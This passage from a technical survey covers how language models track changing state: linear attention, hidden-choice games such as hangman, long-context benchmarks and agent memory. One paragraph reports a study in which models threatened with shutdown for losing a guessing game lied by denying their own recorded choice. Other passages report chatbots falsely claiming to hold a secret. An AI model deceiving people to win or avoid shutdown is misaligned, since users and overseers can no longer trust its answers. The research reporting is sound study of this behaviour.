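This kind of feedback makes training slow. A transformer training on a text of 8,000 tokens processes all of them at once, because the text already supplies every next token. A network with feedback has to finish each token before it can start the next. Mozer and colleagues describe some compromises, such as passing the state forward only once per sentence or block of tokens, or adding the feedback late in training, after the network has done most of its learning in the usual parallel way.

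Linear attention is a cheaper form of recurrence. It drops the exponentials from ordinary attention, which makes it possible to add all the keys and values into one matrix:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + k_t v_t^\top, \qquad o_t = S_t^\top q_t = \sum_{j\le t}(q_t\cdot k_j)\,v_j$$

After adding a pair to the matrix, the model can discard the key and the value, so its memory doesn't grow with the text. In the box story, if the keys of Box A and Box B are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the values are the vectors for "apple" and "peach", then the first row of $S$ is "apple" and the second is "peach". A query for Box A, (1, 0), reads the first row. The matrix stores all the links between boxes and fruits in one place before any query arrives, which is close to the explicit graph that ordinary attention lacks.

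Plain linear attention can only add, however. If Box A later contains a pear instead, the first row becomes "apple" plus "pear". A design called Gated DeltaNet first removes what the key already points to:

$$S_t = \alpha_t\left(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top\right)S_{t-1} + \beta_t k_t v_t^\top$$

The gate $\alpha_t$, between 0 and 1, lets old content fade, and $\beta_t$ sets the strength of the change. If the key has length 1 and both $\alpha_t$ and $\beta_t$ are 1, the new value replaces the old one exactly, and Box A contains only the pear.

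If $\beta_t$ can go up to 2, one update can even perform the swap. Take $k = (1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$ and a value of zero. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 2$, the formula becomes

$$S_t = \begin{pmatrix}0 & 1\\ 1 & 0\end{pmatrix}S_{t-1}$$

which exchanges the two rows. Box A now has the peach, although the update contains no information about fruit. With $\beta$ limited to 1, no single update can do this.

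Dragon Hatchling, a language model design that the company Pathway introduced in 2025, also builds on linear attention. Its designers describe the matrix as a network of artificial neurons whose connections strengthen as the model reads. This network is a graph by construction, but its nodes are neurons rather than objects such as apples and boxes, so it isn't automatically a graph of the scene.

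The weakness of all these designs is their fixed size. If each key has 128 numbers, at most 128 keys can be at right angles to each other. With more keys than that, reading one association also brings in parts of others, whereas a transformer's cache gets longer. Many recent models are therefore hybrids that combine both kinds of layer.

StateBench directly compares transformers with Gated DeltaNet. The researchers trained networks with 275 million parameters on sequences of 8 to 256 changes and tested them on up to 64,000. Gated DeltaNet made almost no mistakes at any length on the first three kinds of change in the hierarchy. On swaps, the version with $\beta$ up to 2 stayed accurate to about ten times the training length, while the version with $\beta$ up to 1 failed once sequences were longer than those in training. The transformers did not fully learn swaps even at the training lengths.

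The advantage largely disappeared in models trained on ordinary text. Olmo 3 7B, a transformer, and its hybrid counterpart both reached only about 90 percent accuracy when new values replaced old ones. On swaps, both were at chance at every length, even though the hybrid has the layers that can exchange two rows in a single update.

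## Hidden choices that were never written down

In the box story, the text determines where the peach is. Suppose instead that a user asks a model to think of a number between 1 and 10 without revealing it, and the model replies that it has one. If it does, the number exists only in the model's vectors, because nobody has written it down. In *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tried this game and two others on models from several companies and concluded that current models cannot hold a hidden choice at all.

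### Ten questions that should get one yes

Each trial of the number game had three messages. The user asked the model to think of a secret integer from 1 to $n$, a reply confirmed that it had, and the user asked whether the integer was $i$. With $n = 10$, the researchers ran 200 separate trials for each value of $i$.

If the model picks a number $x$ before the question and answers honestly, it says yes exactly when $i = x$. Let $P(x)$ be the probability that it picks $x$, and let $[i=x]$ be 1 if the two numbers are equal and 0 otherwise. Then

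$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} P(\text{yes}\mid i) = \sum_{x=1}^{n} P(x)\sum_{i=1}^{n}[i=x] = \sum_{x=1}^{n}P(x) = 1$$

The inner sum is 1 because each $x$ matches exactly one question. The model may pick some numbers more often than others. If it picks 7 in 60 percent of trials and 3 in the rest, the "yes" rates are 0.6 and 0.4, which still add up to 1. The proof only requires that the choice doesn't depend on the question.

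Eleven of the 17 models had a sum below 0.05, which means they almost always said no. The other six varied widely:

| Model | Sum of "yes" rates |
|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.205 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.465 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.640 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.980 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 1.085 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 1.195 |

Huang and colleagues suggest that the models estimate how likely a guess is to be right. With ten numbers to choose from, any one guess is usually wrong, so "no" is the safer reply. The sum also depended heavily on how many numbers there were. For the August version of GPT-4o, it was 2.18 with three numbers, meaning the model said yes to about two of the three, and only 0.08 with twenty.

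A sum far from 1 shows that the model is not accurately reporting a number it chose beforehand. A sum near 1 is much weaker evidence that it is, because a model without a number could answer yes to each question 10 percent of the time and also produce a sum of 1. Telling the two apart requires putting all ten questions to copies of the same conversation. A model with a number answers yes exactly once, while a model without one does so only 39 percent of the time.

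### Where chance can enter

The researchers wrote the acknowledgement ("Got it! I've thought of an integer…") themselves and inserted it as the model's reply, so every trial had the same tokens up to the question.

Because the cache depends only on the text and the model's weights, chance enters (tiny rounding differences aside) only when the software samples the next token from the model's probabilities. Kocakir and Ugurdag (2026), in *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It*, and Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, both start from this fact. Write $K_t = F(x_1,\dots,x_t)$ for the cache after $t$ tokens. If the cache contains a secret number $s$, there must be some way $g$ of reading it out, so

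$$s = g(K_t) = g(F(x_1,\dots,x_t))$$

Two conversations with the same tokens must then contain the same number, so we can rule out without an experiment that a model in the number game picked 3 in one such trial and 8 in another.

A random choice can survive only if the sampled tokens encode it. If a model writes its own acknowledgement, it might happen to use "Got it!" for odd numbers and "Okay!" for even ones. But identifying one of ten equally likely numbers takes about 3.3 bits, and a short stock reply carries little information, or none if the user dictated it.

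The argument does not rule out a model that makes the same choice every time. A model might select 7 whenever it reads this request, store that in the vectors at "integer", and use it to answer the later question. GPT-4o comes close to behaving this way at a sampling temperature of 0.1, which is low enough that the software nearly always picks the most probable token. It answered yes to 7 in 89.5 percent of trials, to 6 in 8.5 percent and to 8 in 0.5 percent, for a sum of 0.985. Judged by the sum alone, the model appears to have chosen a number, nearly always 7.

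GPT-4o might still have worked out each answer from scratch. At the default temperature, 7 was the only number that got a yes more than half the time (60.5 percent), and a low temperature makes the more likely answer even more likely. The number game records only answers, so to find out whether GPT-4o had already settled on 7, researchers would need to read the number from its vectors before the question and then change it, as they did with the tags in the restaurant stories.

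Some evidence suggests that models don't keep even a fixed choice from one turn to the next. In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave models ten candidates, told them to choose one secretly, and had another model ask yes-or-no questions. After each turn, they used a separate copy of the conversation to ask the model which candidate it had selected. GPT-4o ran at temperature 0, so chance played almost no part. Still, when the candidates were numbers, its answer changed in 43 percent of turns, and every dialogue contained at least one change. Nearly every dialogue with the other models they tested also contained at least one.

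Luo and colleagues interpret this as a belief that drifts. Shkolnikov objects that the model had no belief that could drift, because each new turn changes the text and the model computes a new answer from it. To test this, Shkolnikov showed Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B ten options and told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". When asked later, the models spread their answers over the ten options. When the context stated that the secret choice was number 8, the models put about 99.9 percent of the answer probability on that option, and the drift almost disappeared. In a third version, the software sampled a choice and wrote it into the conversation, and the models kept to it in about 99 percent of cases.

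Shkolnikov's explanation fits both sets of results better. The drift is evidence against a fixed choice, though, because a model that chose a candidate at the start and kept using it would have output the same one each time.

A model cannot have a hidden fact that the text leaves open and that differs from one run to the next. It can still have hidden state that the text determines, such as the binding tags in the restaurant stories.

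### Many possible answers at once

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, illustrated this with the game of twenty questions, in which one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it. On their account, a chatbot asked to think of an object never picks one. It produces each answer to fit the earlier ones, so all the objects that fit remain possible "in superposition", and each answer removes some of them.

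One proposed check works with chat programs that can regenerate a reply. The user gives up, asks for the object, and then regenerates the answer. Sometimes the program names a different object that fits the earlier answers equally well, which could not happen if it had picked one at the start. *Demystifying the oracle* (2026) turns the idea into a classroom exercise and compares it to physicist John Wheeler's "surprise version" of the guessing game, in which the object is determined only through the questions.

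Playing this way need not produce any errors. Suppose an honest player picks a number from 1 to 10 at random. The chance that it is above 6 is 4/10, and if it is, the chance that it is 7 is 1/4. A player without a number can say yes to the first question with probability 4/10 and, after a yes, to the second with probability 1/4. In general, let $C$ be the set of secrets that fit all the answers so far. For a question $q$, the player gives reply $r$ with probability

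$$P(r) = \frac{\text{number of secrets in } C \text{ for which } r \text{ is the right reply to } q}{\text{number of secrets in } C}$$

Every possible game then has the same probability as it would with an honest player. Kocakir and Ugurdag simulated both kinds of player in a harder number game, and a sensible opponent needed 5.92 guesses on average against either kind.

A player without a secret contradicts itself only when it fails to check each reply against all the earlier ones, but models often fail to do this. Mozer and colleagues asked Gemini 3 (Fast) to think of a number between 1 and 100 and answer guesses with "higher" or "lower". It answered "lower" to 60, "lower" to 41 and then "higher" to 70. They add that developers may have trained other models to avoid this mistake.

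### Longer games

In Huang and colleagues' second game, a model has to think of an object and then answer up to 250 questions about its volume, length, weight, density or hardness, such as whether it is heavier than an elephant. The game stops with a contradiction once no object on a list of 60 fits all the answers. GPT-4o mini contradicted itself in all 200 trials, after 41 questions on average. GPT-4o lasted about 75 questions on average and answered all 250 without a contradiction in 13.5 percent of its trials.

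The researchers attribute these failures mainly to the missing object. Their own control conditions suggest otherwise:

| What GPT-4o received | Trials without a contradiction |
|---|---|
| Only the game | 13.5% |
| Correct rankings of the objects | 3.0% |
| The chosen object, stated at every step | 21.0% |
| Both | 27.5% |

GPT-4o still failed in nearly four fifths of trials when it was given the object, and in nearly three quarters when it was given the rankings as well, which suggests that the missing object was not the main problem. Even a low error rate per question is enough to fail most trials. If every question carries the same risk, a model that avoids a contradiction on 99.2 percent of questions will pass only 13.5 percent of 250-question trials, and one that does so on 99.5 percent will pass 27.5 percent. Occasional mistakes in comparing objects could therefore explain many of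 the failures.

The third game is a magic trick in which the model has to think of four numbers and rearrange them mentally. Take 4, 9, 2, 7:

1. Repeat the list, which gives 4 9 2 7 4 9 2 7, and move the first number to the end: 9 2 7 4 9 2 7 4.
2. Put the first three numbers somewhere in the middle, for example 4 9 9 2 7 2 7 4. The first and last numbers are now always equal.
3. Set the first number, 4, aside. Put the next one somewhere in the middle, then discard the first two. This might leave 9 7 2 7 4.
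4. Move the first number to the end seven times, which gives 2 7 4 9 7.
5. Remove the second number and move the first to the end. After four rounds of this, only 4 is left.

The last number always equals the one set aside, even though versions of the trick differ in how many numbers the player moves and discards. The researchers asked each model for both numbers and counted a success if they matched.

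Most models that answered directly succeeded in less than 7 percent of trials. The best, Llama 3.1 405B, succeeded in 26 percent. Writing out steps raised GPT-4o from 2.0 to 20.7 percent and DeepSeek-V3 from 2.7 to 32.0 percent. Among models trained to reason in writing before they answer, o3-mini reached 96.7 percent and DeepSeek-R1 100 percent, although o4-mini reached only 36 percent.

Here too, the researchers had scripted all the model's earlier replies, such as "Okay! I've got 4 numbers." DeepSeek-R1 could therefore choose its numbers only after the final question, and then carry out the whole trick in its written reasoning. The models that answered directly had to do both in a single pass through their layers. Their failures may come from the limit on successive changes as much as from the lack of a stored choice. The scoring also has a loophole, because a model can pass by naming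 any number twice. About two thirds of the successes of o1-mini and o4-mini involved the number seven.

### Hangman with private notes

In hangman, one player thinks of a word and the other guesses letters. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) proves a theorem about players that see only the visible conversation. Suppose the board shows six blanks, the word could be "planet" or "jungle", and the opponent guesses A. The right reply is yes for "planet" and no for "jungle". But the conversation so far is the same in both cases, so the model's reply probabilities are also the same and cannot be right for both words.

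They conclude that no such player can guarantee both that the secret stays open and that its answers fit one fixed word. The proof shows only that the player fails for at least one of the two words. A model that always chose "planet" and answered accordingly would meet both requirements. When Baldelli and colleagues asked the tested models for the secret word, GPT-OSS 120B named "planet" most often, GPT-OSS 20B "python" and Qwen3 235B "apple". Favouring one word can make a player consistent, but an opponent who has played before can guess that word.

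To measure consistency, the researchers stopped each game after four turns and copied the conversation. In one copy, they asked the model for its word. In the others, they asked yes-or-no questions about that word and four others that fitted the board. The model passed if it said yes to the word it had given and no to the other four. The table gives the percentage of 50 games that each model passed.

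| What the model can read | GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-OSS 120B | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible conversation | 2 | 12 | 4 | 12 |
| The same, with one of four retrieval memories | 0–6 | 6–14 | 2–6 | 2–8 |
| All its earlier reasoning | 94 | 82 | 94 | 98 |
| Private notes, rewritten after each turn | 76 | 98 | 92 | 100 |

Retrieval memories, which store facts from a conversation and look them up later, did not help because they saved the wrong facts. One recorded that the user wanted to guess the letter H. The private notes contained the word itself and usually took fewer than 100 tokens. Keeping all the earlier reasoning took about ten times as much context.

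Earlier reasoning was less reliable in a second task, where the model played a patient with an undisclosed illness. The four models passed between 16 and 82 percent of the time when all their earlier reasoning was available.

The researchers also tried hangman on three commercial chatbots in November 2025. A summary of Gemini 3's reasoning showed that it chose "GALAXY" on the first turn. When the user guessed A, it chose a new word, "JUNGLE", and answered that there was no A. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also played as if they had a word. When the user pressed them, all three admitted that they had none.

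### Whether the reasoning is still there

Shanahan and colleagues noted in 2023 that a hidden monologue recording the object would solve the problem. Reasoning models now write such a monologue in tokens that the user usually does not see. It can preserve the choice only if the service feeds those tokens back to the model on the next turn.

Services differ in whether they keep a model's earlier reasoning. Anthropic's API keeps it by default for Claude Opus 4.5 and later, Sonnet 4.6 and later, Haiku 5.5, and all Fable and Mythos models, according to *Context windows*, a page of the company's developer documentation. For older models, including Sonnet 4.5, it removes the reasoning from earlier turns. Developers can override either default. OpenAI describes each request for text as "independent and stateless", so an application must resend any earlier output that the model is to use. Kocakir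 and Ugurdag report that OpenAI's guidance describes conversations in which the reasoning is discarded after each turn, but that newer options let developers carry it forward.

Someone who doesn't know what a service keeps in the model's input can easily misread a failure. Mozer and colleagues repeated their game with Gemini 3 Thinking, which chose 42 in its reasoning. It correctly answered "lower" to a guess of 60, but when the user guessed 42, it answered "lower" again. They state that the 42 was still in the model's input, which would make this a failure to use a written number. If the program had dropped the reasoning, as apparently happened in the hangman game, "lower" would be consistent with the visible conversation.

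The same question affects tests for lying. In *Lying to Win*, Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues (2026) made three models write their chosen object in a separate field at every turn of a guessing game. They then asked about each remaining candidate in a separate copy of the conversation and counted it as deception if the model denied them all. No model did so under ordinary rules. When the instructions said the model would be shut down if it lost, Qwen3 235B denied every candidate in 42 percent of games and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 27 percent. These denials contradicted the choices the models had written down. Without such a record, a model might deny every candidate simply because each one is probably wrong.

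In the latest test, on 26 November 2026, Kocakir and Ugurdag played five games of Bulls and Cows with ChatGPT Voice, which runs on OpenAI's GPT-Live model. The host chooses a five-digit number without repeated digits. After each guess, the host says how many of the guessed digits are in the right place and how many belong elsewhere in the number. After every answer, a program worked out which of the 27,216 possible numbers were still consistent with the answers so far.

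In all five games, ChatGPT claimed to have a number but contradicted itself between the fourth and seventh answers. In one game, its first six answers left 73685 as the only possible number, but when the researchers guessed it, ChatGPT replied that just two digits were in the right place. At the end, it named a number in four games and said it had forgotten the number in the other. Each number it named conflicted with at least four of its answers in that game. Compared with simulated players, it behaved most like one that considers the earlier answers on about 30 percent of turns, though five games allow only a rough estimate.

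Scoring a guess requires comparing five digits mentally, so a host that actually had a number could also make mistakes. The experiment didn't include a version in which ChatGPT was given the number, which would have separated scoring errors from the lack of a stored number. It is also undocumented whether the voice service keeps any reasoning between turns.

They propose having a server, rather than the model, draw the number and score each guess in code. The server would also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the number before the first guess. The fingerprint doesn't reveal the number, but the player can use it after the game to check that the number never changed.

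## Consistency over long texts and conversations

A model that plays hangman without writing down a secret word has no fixed word to stay consistent with. But when a text describes every change to an object, it contains all the information needed to track that object, so a wrong answer means the model used the information badly.

Kim and Schuster introduced the seven-box task in 2023 to measure this. According to Tang and colleagues, early results showed that pretrained models could follow several changes to a limited extent, and that training on program code improved this significantly. One plausible reason is that programs constantly give variables new values. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models*, which tested DeepSeek, Gemma and Llama 2 models, notes that smaller models often strayed from the required format or left out some boxes, so part of their score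 reflected how well they followed instructions. The box task is also short, with at most 12 operations. Tests from 2025 and 2026 go up to thousands of changes and vary widely in how much a model may write before it answers.

### With and without written steps

Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *WMIP*, gave 18 models stories about points. In one, Leo and Carol have 15 points each and James has 18. Carol gives Leo 2, and Leo then loses 2 and another 3, leaving him with 12. The models had to reply with a single number, using at most 16 tokens. In a second condition, the researchers asked for written steps and allowed 512 tokens.

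| Model | Number only, 3 to 7 changes | Number only, 10 to 100 changes | Written steps, 3 to 7 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, reasoning off | 93% | 15% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 82% | 14% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 65% | 6% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52% | 4% | 100% |
| All 18 models | 32% | 4% | 88% |

The averages without steps are somewhat too low, because some models started explaining and reached the limit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached it this way in all 140 of the longer stories. But with 100 changes, 329 of the 360 replies contained exactly one number, and only three of those were right.

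The limit on chains of dependent changes probably doesn't explain these errors. The order of gains and losses doesn't affect the total, so a model could add them in parallel. Stories that stated a new colour, place or status each time were much easier, with 90 percent accuracy, since the last mention gives the answer. Models can also lose track of a fact that never changes when other things do. In one condition, no operation changed the score of the person in question, so the right answer was the starting score. Nine models took this test on the researchers' own machines, and 86 of their 95 correctly formatted answers were wrong.

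Models can handle much longer tasks when they write out their reasoning. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) had models look up the values of a list of keys and add them, and measured the longest list each model summed correctly at least 80 percent of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Models without a chain of thought managed only a few.

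### Texts of up to half a million tokens

*LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models on much longer texts, of 8,000 to 512,000 tokens. One task is a cup game with 100 tables, each with five cups and three balls. The text lists swaps of two cups at one table after another, and the model must say where the three balls at one of the tables end up. In the coin task, the text adds coins to piles, removes them, or swaps two piles. The market task lists orders to buy, sell or cancel, and asks how much a new order would trade and at what price.

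In texts of 512,000 tokens, GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, and Gemini 3.5 Flash often did no better on these three tasks than naive guesses, such as picking a random cup for each ball or answering with the starting number of coins. The same models were nearly perfect at finding single facts in texts of that length.

The leading models did better on shorter texts. Yen and colleagues put their six state-tracking tasks on a common scale, where 1 is one standard deviation above the average for all models and lengths. GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell from 2.07 at 8,000 tokens to 1.28 at 128,000, and Opus 4.8's fell from 2.04 to 0.82. The naive guesses scored −0.16 and −0.40, so the leading models were still well ahead at 128,000 tokens.

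The models could reason in these runs, but the researchers told them not to use code, and thinking models had about 16,000 extra tokens. At the longest length, that is one extra token for every 32 tokens of text. This might be enough for a model that picks out the relevant swaps, since only about one in a hundred concerns the table in question. One Qwen 3.5 model instead worked through every swap in order and ran out of tokens at swap 817. For the open models, raising the limit from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens sometimes helped, but raising it to 32,000 gave no further improvement.

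Swaps were harder than additions here too. When Yen and colleagues raised the share of swaps in the coin task from 10 to 90 percent, scores on shorter texts fell by as much as half. At 128,000 tokens, both versions scored about 60 percent, which is worse than repeating the starting numbers. (The benchmark also has a chess task, but it asks for the move that a particular player made, so a model could have the position exactly right and still fail.)

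### Length and outdated values

Long texts contain more outdated facts and more of everything else, and either might cause the errors. Guo and Guo (2026) separated these two possible causes in *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering*. They used logs in which someone grants, withdraws or restores a service's access to a database, and the model has to decide whether the service may write to the database now. Each log is paired with another that differs only in the order or one detail of the deciding events, and this difference reverses the right answer. A model that ignores the difference gets one of the two wrong and scores 50 percent.

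The researchers gave the same models either the whole log or a short description of the current state, which a program had computed from the events, and compared the results.

| Model | Events | Whole log | Current state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 256 | 48% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 256 | 72% | 94% |
| GPT-OSS 120B, with reasoning | 256 | 95% | 99% |
| GPT-OSS 120B, with reasoning | 1,024 | 87% | 99% |

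Qwen2.5-14B scored 83 percent on logs of eight events. Stronger models and written reasoning delayed the decline, but QwQ-32B, a smaller reasoning model, also dropped from 85 percent at 256 events to 52 percent at 1,024.

Guo and Guo then varied the number of updates to the service separately from the length of the log. Going from 3 updates to 17 made almost no difference to two Qwen models. Their scores for telling the two answers apart, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, fell by 0.07 to 0.13 with either more events about other services or simply a longer log. This would be expected if attention is diluted as texts grow. It is compatible with the earlier finding that nearly all of one Qwen model's wrong answers were old values of the same variable. That finding concerns what the model says when it fails, and an old value is the obvious wrong answer, so it doesn't imply that more old values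 cause more failures. The estimates don't rule out a small effect of outdated values.

The errors were mostly wrongful refusals. When a log granted access, withdrew it and later restored it, Qwen2.5-14B wrongly refused 11 of 19 requests at 64 events, and the 7B model refused 15. An alarming withdrawal notice about one service also made the 7B model refuse a request for another service whose access was valid. CodeLlama's removal tag similarly suppressed an object whichever box the question was about. Guo and Guo did not establish that the Qwen models use such a tag, but patching could test this.

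### Two histories that lead to the same state

Guo and Guo's twins test whether a model distinguishes histories that end in different states. Vafa and colleagues measure this too, and they separately measure whether a model treats two histories the same way when they end in the same state. Both of their measures use the continuations that a model accepts after a given history. A model accepts a continuation if it gives every token in it a probability above some threshold, which is 1 percent in their main tests.

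The *compression* score is based on pairs of histories that lead to the same state, such as swapping the apple and the peach twice and not swapping them. It is the share of these pairs for which the model accepts exactly the same continuations after both histories.

After one swap, "Box A contains the peach" and "Box B contains the apple" become acceptable, and neither is acceptable without the swap. The *distinction* measure scores how well the model detects these differences. For example, a model might correctly accept "Box A contains the peach" only after the swap, but wrongly accept "Box A contains the pear" only after the swap as well, and miss the change in Box B. Its recall is 1/2, because it detected one of the two real differences, and its precision is also 1/2, because only one of the two differences it drew is real.

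The taxi-route tests used three training sets: shortest routes through Manhattan, shortest routes with randomly altered street lengths, and random walks.

| Training routes | Valid next turn | Location found by probe | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Altered shortest | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
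| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

A probe could find the taxi's location in more than 90 percent of cases, even in the models that did worst on the other measures. Those models were also fragile. When the researchers replaced 1 percent of the turns with random valid ones, the model trained on shortest routes produced valid routes 69 percent of the time, down from 99 percent. With 10 percent replaced, that fell to 8 percent. The model trained on random walks still produced valid routes every time with 10 percent of its turns replaced, and 74 percent of the time with three quarters replaced.

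That model's compression score of only 0.50 is therefore hard to interpret. The measure is strict, because a pair of routes fails if even one continuation falls just above the threshold after one route and just below it after the other. But scattered small errors do not explain all of the model's failures. Vafa and colleagues added random mistakes to correct routes at the model's error rate, and the street map they reconstructed from those routes was much closer to the real one than the map from the model's routes.

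Similarly, an Othello model trained on synthetic games usually treated different openings alike when they led to the same board, while one trained on championship games mostly did not. Championship games, like the shortest taxi routes, cover only a small part of what the rules allow, so the training data contains fewer ways of reaching the same state.

The researchers also tested large language models on puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the whole arrangement. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it accepted the same further clues in only 21 percent of cases. The best of the eight models, Qwen 1.5 110B, reached 53 percent. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and the test should be repeated on newer ones, particularly those that reason in writing and could list the remaining arrangements before judging a clue.

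### Facts that arrive over several turns

In conversations, users often add or correct details as they go. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, simulated this with 15 models and six kinds of task. They gave each model the same information either all at once or spread over several turns. Performance was 39 percent lower on average when the information was spread out. The models' abilities declined somewhat, but their reliability fell much more, and they did not recover after making a mistake.

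A model's mistakes become part of the text it reads next. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* found that models that do not reason in writing make more mistakes once their earlier mistakes are in the context. Removing the earlier turns reduced this effect. Reasoning models didn't have this problem, possibly because they did not refer back to their earlier answers, judging by their written reasoning.

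Later work disputes whether these failures have much to do with keeping track of facts. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that models misjudge what the user wants, and report that a method aimed at this problem considerably reduces the drop.

Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) state in *Found in Conversation* that even leading models still have the problem, and they trained smaller models to overcome it. Each model learned to match, when information was spread over several turns, its own behaviour when it saw all the information in one message. After training, models with 3 to 14 billion parameters reached 92 to 100 percent of their single-message performance. The training left the architecture unchanged, so the failures in these conversations do not come from a fixed limit on what a transformer can keep track of. However,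 the tasks needed far fewer updates than a log of 1,024 events.

### What agents keep in files and notes

Despite these weaknesses, AI agents now complete long pieces of work. The evaluation group METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, base the claim in their title on METR's evaluations of public models, and add that the capabilities are also getting harder to measure. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the trend in time horizons and found that their doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation of the analysis. The horizons themselves are less certain, because a systematic error as large as the differences between the people who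 timed the tasks would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

An agent on a long programming job makes many changes, but it can open a file to see its current contents, so it rarely has to work them out from the history of edits. In the LEAPS code task, the model can't do this. It sees some files and a long series of edits, and has to write out a few lines as they stand at the end. The 30 models averaged about 30 percent on texts of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. This is compatible with the time-horizon result, because a time horizon measures what a model can do with its files, tools and written reasoning.

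METR's figures don't show how much each of these contributes. Controlled comparisons suggest that explicit records contribute a lot when there are many updates. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) tested StateMem, a memory system that maintains a record of the current state, on questions designed to trap models that rely on outdated information. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 0.363 with StateMem and 0.149 with the full transcript. The smaller Qwen-3.5-9B scored 0.233 with StateMem and 0.149 with the full transcript. It did about as well with GraphRAG, which retrieves facts from an explicit graph, as with StateMem, scoring 0.224. On questions that only required finding a fact, the full transcript worked about as well as StateMem or slightly better.

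Telling a model to take notes doesn't ensure that it keeps track of the current state. Guo and Guo had Qwen2.5-14B rewrite a ledger of the current state after every 16 events. By 256 events, its answers were no better than chance. The model dropped entries that it judged inactive, and only 8 of 80 final ledgers still mentioned the service being asked about, even though the ledgers used an average of only 171 of the 256 tokens allowed. The same model made one error in interpreting 35,744 individual log lines. It answered 80 percent of questions correctly when a program applied these interpretations to the record, but only about 59 percent when it had to apply them itself.

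Searching the log for relevant lines has a different weakness. Suppose $m$ events concern one service, alternating between grants and withdrawals, and a memory keeps $b$ lines that it selects without regard to their order. Two logs that differ only in which of the last two events came last then look the same, unless the memory happens to keep one of those two lines. Guo and Guo prove that the average error over such pairs is at least

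$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{b}{m-1}$$

With 17 events and 4 retained lines, the figure is 25 percent no matter how good the model reading them is. Keeping the latest event that took effect for each part of the state avoids the problem.

### What answers reveal about where the state is

In their test prompt, Hou and colleagues tell the model that it cannot refer back to the starting scores, but its attention heads can still read them at every layer. Hou and colleagues therefore say that final answers cannot show whether a model maintains a state or recomputes it.

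Two of Guo and Guo's memory systems show how different methods can produce equal scores. One updates its record as each event arrives, before it receives a question. The other stores the whole log and, once it has the question, selects the lines the answer depends on. Models did equally well with either system at 256 events in the access task. The systems are explicit versions of two hypotheses about transformers, that they update state while reading or that they assemble it at the question, and the scores do not distinguish between them.

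Yen and colleagues presented the market orders in reverse. A model that updates a record of the market as it reads should do much worse on this version, because each cancellation comes before the order it cancels. Yet in the models they compared, scores on the original and reversed versions mostly differed by less than three percentage points. This favours the view that the models work out the state of the market when they reach the question, though only weakly for the longer texts, where both versions were so hard that a difference might not show.

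Hou and colleagues asked models for a person's score after the first, second or third change to it. Average accuracy was 53, 36 and 30 percent respectively, so models did worst on the latest score. A model that kept a running total should have the latest score most readily available, whereas a model that added up the changes only when asked would have more to add for later scores. But errors in a running total would also build up with each change, and several models' replies were often cut off, so this too is only a hint that models add up the changes when asked.

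A model fails the compression measure when it accepts different continuations after two histories that lead to the same state. Such a failure supports the firmer conclusion that the model's predictions depend on something besides that state.

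## Whether a state rebuilt on demand counts as persistent

Suppose a model reads the box story and stores the two original pairings and the fact that a swap took place. It doesn't work out that Box A holds the peach until someone asks about Box A, but it always answers correctly. People who agree on all of this can still disagree about whether the model kept track of the peach, because they mean different things by "state".

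### Three views of one mechanism

On the held-state view, a state is something the model carries along and revises. Mozer and colleagues argue for this view on the grounds that the state of a changing world depends on the previous state and the latest event, so tracking it means keeping a current value and updating it. In their account, a transformer leaves its old vectors unchanged and often doesn't select the relevant ones until they are needed, so it is doing lookup, which is "conceptually distinct" from maintaining a state.

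The step from dependence to updating is doubtful, because each state of the world can depend on the last without having to be calculated from it. Mozer and colleagues partly allow for this. They write that tracking is essential to understanding language "regardless of how tracking is achieved", and they credit much of the transformer's success to turning state tracking into retrieval. One example is the latch problem of the 1990s, in which a network must remember one early piece of information through a long input. The problem was hard enough for recurrent networks to motivate a new design, but a transformer just reads the early input again. Their case for recurrence rests largely on depth and the computing resources required, and it would still hold under a broader definition of state.

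They also describe a belief state as a "compact, sufficient summary" of what is known about the world. A transformer's cache is sufficient, since it determines every answer the text supports, but it grows with each token and so isn't compact.

The implicit-state view is one that Henderson's account invites, since it counts the whole set of vectors a network attends to as the network's state and leaves the relations between entities implicit in them. One can extend this into an argument about boxes:

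1. The vectors stay in the cache.
2. Together they determine which object is where.
3. A model represents whatever its stored vectors determine.
4. So the state persists, although no part of the model contains it.

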